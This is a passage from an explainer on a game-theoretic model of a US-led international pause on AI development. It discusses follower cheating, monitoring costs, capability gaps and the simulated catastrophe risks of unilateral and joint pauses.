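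Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. The example also assumes that the leader loses something important as soon as the follower overtakes the leader's frozen models. If only the final milestone matters, the follower's cheating may achieve nothing. In one run of the model, the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, but the leader still finishes first because its research is much faster.

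The threat to resume development can also fail if a race is too dangerous. At the 80% risk in Gan's main scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than race, so the follower could cheat without fearing a response. Safety research makes the threat believable after about six months, but the shrinking response time ends the agreement after about ten months. Countries that most feared a catastrophe might therefore struggle to start the agreement they wanted.

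### How the gap affects an agreement

In this model, a less capable rival is easier to hold to an agreement if it also has less computing power and depends on the leader's discoveries. The gap in months doesn't capture this difference. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for in the main example.

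The problem is worse if the two countries are equally capable, since either can move ahead as soon as it cheats. An agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a country needs to gain 12 months of progress to win a decisive advantage, the agreement can last about 12 months. If six months is enough, the countries can't sustain an agreement.

Measures that widen the American lead could also give inspectors more time. Halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months. The response time would shrink more slowly if both countries installed fewer chips during the pause.

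But a wider gap can make the follower less willing to comply. The main example gives each country an equal chance of controlling the future if they race, and an equal share if they cooperate. If the leader's share rises to 55%, the follower gains less from cooperation and has a stronger reason to cheat. The agreement then lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9, and at 60% it lasts 2.9 months. The benefit of having more time to catch a weak follower cheating could therefore disappear unless the leader offered the follower a larger share of the gains.

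Safety research could be part of that offer. Gan estimates that the agreement could last 25.5 months if the follower did as much safety research as the leader and inspectors could verify it. Cooperation would be safer and therefore more valuable to both countries, so they would also be willing to pay for more monitoring.

An agreement helps mainly by letting the leader wait longer. In the simulations, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the global chance of a catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a joint pause of the same length reduces it only slightly further, to 27%. But if the leader waits alone for more than 12 months, the follower overtakes it. A joint pause of 24 months cuts the chance to 7% if the first country to finish can prevent a disaster from the other's AI. If it can't, and the follower later completes its own systems, the chance is 79% despite the pause.
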